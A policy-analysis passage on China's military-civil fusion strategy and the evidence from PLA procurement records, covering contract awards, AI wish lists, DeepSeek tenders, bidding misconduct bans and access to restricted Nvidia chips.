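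On 30 July 2026 Xi told a Politburo study session that China should make more military use of unmanned and AI technology. Xinhua's official English report, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), says the goal is to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Neither this report nor Xinhua's Chinese readout mentions military-civil fusion. But only the Chinese version includes a paragraph in which Xi calls a stronger "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力) essential to military modernization, asks for better cooperation between military and civilian authorities, and tells ministries and local governments to give defence their full support.

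The phrase "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities" now covers much of what "military-civil fusion" used to. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, reports the Pentagon's view that Chinese leaders have made fusion part of this broader concept. Xi had already used the phrase in October 2017, when fusion was at its most prominent.

Martinson found that Xi and the government's annual work report both seem to have last used "military-civil fusion" in 2019, as American criticism grew. He argues that Beijing hid the policy and kept pursuing it. The Party charter still listed the strategy after its 2022 revision, and Shandong's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. The Qingdao laboratory dropped the term from its name but continued the same kind of work. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found that listed firms were also obscuring the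 name of a state fusion fund that had invested in them. McFaul and colleagues are less sure why the term faded, but agree that the goals have stayed the same.

The surviving offices and renamed laboratory are strong evidence that China did not give up the policy. They are weaker evidence that the policy works, since a commission can stay open for years without achieving much.

The episode also shows that policy texts are good evidence of what leaders want officials to work on and which ministry is responsible, but not of whether a company cooperated or a product worked. An omission from these texts also proves very little. For example, Martinson cites Xi's 2013 speech on making China a maritime power. The published summary had no naval content, but staff at Xiamen University mistakenly put the full text online, and in it Xi called for faster naval modernization.

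### How far the policy compels firms

American officials have described military-civil fusion as a way for the PLA to take whatever technology it wants from any company. In October 2019 Vice President Mike Pence said that firms in China, including foreign ones, had to share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat". In January 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made a similar claim about Chinese companies and researchers. The State Department's *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* also listed forced technology transfer and theft among China's methods.

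Bitzinger, Evron and Yang note in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that Beijing presents military-civil fusion as a cornerstone of national rejuvenation. The 2017 plan describes an exchange that also benefits the civilian economy. Chinese officials have also accused Washington of hypocrisy, because the Pentagon works closely with American technology companies and Chinese experts study those ties as a model. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, partly conceded the point in *The PRC's "Military-Civil Fusion" Strategy Is a Global Security Threat* (2020). He accepted that any government wants its military to have the best available technology, but objected to how aggressively and coercively China pursued it.

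Kania and Laskai found no law requiring companies to take part in military-civil fusion. The Party charter binds only Party members and merely lists fusion among the strategies they should carry out. China's legislature put a fusion law on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by late 2018, but made little progress over the next two years. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a law was holding the policy back. The National Security Law of 2015 obliges companies to help safeguard national security, and officials could stretch such vague duties to cover military technology. But Kania and Laskai did not think such laws amounted to a system of compulsory technology transfer.

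Pence and Pompeo were therefore wrong about the law, though the lack of a legal requirement protects Chinese companies less than it would American ones. Kania and Laskai accept that the Party can force a firm to hand over a particular technology without any statute, but they doubt that it can run a defence industry this way. Companies resist even simpler demands. When regulators asked the ride-hailing firm Didi for user data, it printed the data on paper to make them harder to use. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of private high-tech firms did defence work, up from less than 1 percent in 2010, and mostly in auxiliary roles. Civilian customers often paid better, and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had overseas business to protect.

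A low share of firms can still matter if it includes the right ones. Emily Weinstein's reply from CSET, *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts* (2021), pointed to civilian organizations that were already helping, such as the genomics company BGI, which Reuters had found working with the Chinese military. Later assessments also give the policy more weight. Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* that the policy was a consequential part of China's strategy, especially in fields such as AI and robotics. Lee (2025) judges in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* that it has accelerated PLA modernization. McFaul and colleagues are more cautious. They find newer suppliers active in military AI but cannot tell whether the policy brought them in.

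AI may make it less useful to coerce companies. An official can order a company to hand over a trained model, but the PLA would also need people to adapt it to military data, fix its errors and update it as the enemy changes tactics. A force that keeps learning during a war, as Sheng, Liang and Song envision, would need such help for years, and reluctant engineers could do the work badly without openly refusing.

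## What procurement records show about civilian AI reaching the PLA

When the PLA buys something openly, it usually publishes a request for bids and later a notice naming the winner. These records are the best public evidence of whether civilian suppliers sell AI to the military. CSET built two datasets from 2023 and 2024 records, one of award notices and one of requests.

### Who wins the contracts

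McFaul and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related award notices, and a person decided when the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition of AI included drones, specialized chips and data processing. Of the 1,560 organizations that won a contract, they studied the 338 that won at least two. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions (mostly universities) and nontraditional vendors, which are companies that report no state ownership.

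| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 411 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

The two counts for state-owned enterprises follow from other figures in the study. About a quarter of all the notices gave no value.

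Nontraditional vendors make up 72 percent of the repeat winners, but eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts are state-owned defence groups or research bodies with long-standing military ties. This is because the nontraditional vendors are numerous but most win few contracts. They average about three each, compared with about ten for a state-owned enterprise. iFlytek Digital, the most successful nontraditional vendor, won 20 contracts, while China Electronics Technology Group Corporation won 90.

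McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent, which widens the gap. China Electronics has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of subsidiaries. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which won the most contracts at 92, had 44 affiliates among the bidders.

State-owned enterprises also won the larger contracts, taking about 63 percent of the disclosed money that went to repeat winners. Their in-house research institutes alone won $132.9 million, more than all 243 vendors combined.

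Vendors classed as nontraditional are not always civilian. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, is classed as nontraditional, but its founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state-owned institute, and two provincial-level governments invested in the company. The sale is still unusual because the PLA has historically bought complete weapons systems only from state-owned groups.

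McFaul and colleagues did not classify another 1,222 organizations that each won a single contract, so it is unclear whether vendors make up three-quarters of all winners. The study's evidence of competition is also weak. Vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, almost the same as state-owned enterprises at 63 percent, but the notices list at most three bidders and so omit many losing bids.

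Some of the clearest civilian suppliers are universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts, Tsinghua University seven and Beijing University of Technology three, including one for a prototype that helps swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together. Beijing University of Technology does not appear in an Australian database of Chinese universities' defence ties.

### What has changed since 2020

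Private suppliers were already common before these datasets begin. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), an earlier CSET study, found 343 AI contracts among 18,354 public equipment contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded between April and November 2020. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues' "emerging" vendors may therefore continue an older pattern.

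The average contract with a disclosed value has stayed small, at $240,000 in 2020 and about $256,000 in 2023–24. The later dataset has far more notices, but much of the difference could come from the method. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched equipment contracts for 14 keywords, whereas the later team used hundreds and included services. Comparing notices within the later dataset is safer, and their number rose by 20 percent, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

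The products the PLA buys have changed more clearly. In 2020, about 35 percent of the AI contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles and 18 percent were for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. PLA units now also ask for large language models, which barely existed as commercial products in 2020.

The PLA's total spending on AI remains a guess. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated it at more than $1.6 billion a year by applying AI's 1.9 percent share of public contracts to an equipment budget of about $86 billion. This assumes that AI takes a similar share of secret purchases. The values disclosed in the later award notices total only $535.5 million over two years.

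### What the PLA asks for

Procurement requests describe what a buyer wants in more detail than award notices do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests and concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. It found no requests for major weapons systems. Many buyers wanted delivery within three to six months. Most budgets were relatively small, though the study gives no figures.

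Such small, quick projects look like trials. They fit the first stage that Sheng, Liang and Song described, in which the PLA adds AI to individual links without rebuilding the whole system. But many requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shut out the newest companies.

The table sorts the main requests into Engstrom's five component systems. Probasco and colleagues did not use his scheme, so the matches are inferences.

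| Component system | What PLA units requested |
|---|---|
| Command | Software that predicts unrest and political tension from news and social media; control of more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles |
| Firepower strike | Help for missiles in telling targets from background clutter; better homing for torpedoes |
| Information confrontation | Tools to make and detect deepfakes; interference with satellite signals; software that hunts for intruders on a network |
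| Reconnaissance intelligence | Detection of submarines from sonar data; ship tracking; calculation of satellites' orbits; damage assessment from drone images |
| Support | Forecasts of weather, tides and underwater temperature; network maintenance; data storage and computing |

The requests cover all five of Engstrom's systems, but this is weak evidence that purchases follow doctrine. The categories include nearly everything a modern military does, so American purchases would cover all five too. A few requests fall outside them. One unit wanted a tool to scan thousands of people's social media accounts for signs of gambling and other activity, and another wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. These requests concern discipline and internal security more than fighting another military's operational system.

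The emphasis within the categories is better evidence. Probasco and colleagues noticed many requests for tools to find ships and submarines and to track satellites, all areas where the United States has an advantage. A force planning to attack an American operational system would want these tools, although any navy worried about American submarines might want sonar software.

Other parts of the theory are harder to find in the procurement records. MDPW calls for AI that identifies weak points in an enemy's system, but Probasco and colleagues describe no request for software that maps an enemy force and ranks its nodes. The closest request they describe is for a platform that maps online communities and predicts how influence campaigns spread through them. They also found only a few requests for damage assessment, the step of the attack cycle that the Pentagon expects the PLA to struggle with.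 The PLA may buy such tools secretly or develop them itself.

Strike systems are probably underrepresented because the study mostly left robotics and autonomous vehicles for later papers. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the same researchers also found AI trials for unmanned combat vehicles. Outsiders cannot easily check the requests because the originals are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to them.

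### DeepSeek, from tender to use

A procurement request shows that a unit wanted something, and a contract award shows that it chose a supplier. Neither proves that the supplier delivered, that the product worked or that soldiers used it. Secret purchases are also mostly hidden. In the 2020 sample, about a quarter of the 66,207 procurement notices were marked confidential or secret.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023, publishes models that anyone can download, so the PLA can use them without the company's cooperation. A contractor adapts the model and supplies the computers. The PLA therefore has less need to coerce a reluctant developer.

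*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identified dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. Private companies won most of the contracts. The numbers are small for a procurement platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, saw a dozen such tenders from 2025 but could not verify all those that Cheung and Lau had seen.

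Some requests for DeepSeek tools are quite specific. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes an August 2025 request for a system that would use DeepSeek to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

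Evidence of performance comes mostly from Chinese researchers' own tests. At Xi'an Technological University, a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers estimated that human planners would need 48 hours, or about 17 seconds per scenario, so the comparison measures volume more than quality of judgement. Other Chinese defence researchers have reported over-aggressive target assignments, fluctuating response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions. A senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute said in 2025 that his team was working with DeepSeek, but this does not show that combat units use it.

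### 100 Trust and false bidding

Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology won one of the biggest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools that Cheung and Lau found. The company is privately owned, has clearance for classified projects and builds its computers mainly around Huawei processors. It has sold equipment worth tens of millions of yuan to the PLA and other defence customers.

On 8 February 2026 the PLA barred 100 Trust from all military procurement for a year. The Cyberspace Force's procurement department had found that the company submitted false materials in a bid, according to *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026). The penalty also covered the company's legal representative and the agent who handled the bid.

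Sun says 100 Trust had won some of the PLA's largest contracts for integrating DeepSeek. But Cheung and Lau say all its defence contracts were for AI hardware, so "integration" may have meant little more than supplying servers that could run the model. If so, the contracts are weaker evidence that the PLA bought civilian AI expertise. The ban was for an offence concerning a bid, so it does not show whether the servers worked.

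Sun sees the case as a sign that demand for military AI exceeds the supply of capable companies, which tempts small, fast-moving firms to exaggerate. That is plausible, but larger and older suppliers cheat too. SecurityWeek's *China’s Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* reports at least 21 penalties for bidding misconduct by cybersecurity companies between 2021 and 2026. In January 2026, the PLA permanently banned a subsidiary of TopSec, a leading security company, after an investigation into collusive bidding.

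Universities may also have engaged in procurement misconduct. *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities*, from NTD, a broadcaster hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, reports that the PLA suspended elite defence universities over bids for simulation and algorithm projects, and that the notices disappeared from the procurement website within days.

Corruption also reaches the officers who run procurement. Sun cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of more than 100 generals and lieutenant generals removed in recent purges, many of them over procurement in the Rocket Force and the equipment development system. He suggests that the purges help private companies by breaking up the relationships that state-owned groups relied on. The purges could equally slow purchases if the remaining officers are afraid to sign contracts.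 CSET's data does not distinguish awards won through bribery from those won on merit.

### Access to chips

Language models need powerful chips, and the United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022. PLA units have kept asking for them. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 name a specific chip, and Nvidia's restricted A100 appears in 177. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The records include failed tenders, so a mention of the A100 does not prove a purchase.

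Other investigators have found completed purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, citing Reuters, reports that Harbin Institute of Technology bought a system with eight A100s in July 2025 and that Beihang University bought a workstation with four in March 2026. Both universities belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with close ties to the arms industry. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

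The chip quantities in these procurement records are tiny compared with the thousands needed to train a leading AI model, but running a finished model takes far fewer. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with two Chinese language models, according to McFaul and Bresnick. The larger model has about 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the 160 gigabytes of memory on two standard H100s. Sixteen would let the laboratory run several copies or adapt the model to its own data.

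The PLA's National University of Defense Technology ordered a 474-node computing cluster for about $55 million, the largest contract in WireScreen's data. That is more than 200 times the average award in CSET's later dataset, so the small software contracts may give a misleading idea of where the money goes.

McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, which suggests that the PLA wants it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, and McFaul and Bresnick accept that many PLA requests demand domestic technology. They cannot tell how widely the PLA uses American hardware.

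### American restrictions and small suppliers

The United States has two main blacklists for these suppliers. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the organizations on it. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, the 1260H list, began as a way to "name and shame" companies (WilmerHale, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, 2026) and now also limits Pentagon purchases. It had 188 entries in June 2026, and the purchasing ban will extend to goods bought through third parties in 2027 (Jamison, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*, 2026). Losing Pentagon business has little effect on a small Chinese company that sells only in China.

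Few small suppliers are on a sanctions or export control list. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that 8 percent of their 273 suppliers were under American export controls or sanctions, and McFaul and colleagues report that the vast majority of their vendors and research institutions are not under sanctions. Listing more small suppliers might not help much because, as Sun points out, the owner of a small company can dissolve it and register the same team under a new name. Among the 374 suppliers in its records, WireScreen found companies with a single employee and some that had switched from food trading to chip distribution in a day.

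Controls on the chips themselves affect small suppliers whether or not they are listed. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages, and Sun argues that the controls have pushed companies towards Huawei's chips and made them more dependent on the Chinese state. Renting computing time is another way around the controls. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force signed a 20-million-yuan agreement with Paratera, a commercial provider. The military sends its work to chips in a Chinese data centre, so there is no shipment for customs officers to stop.
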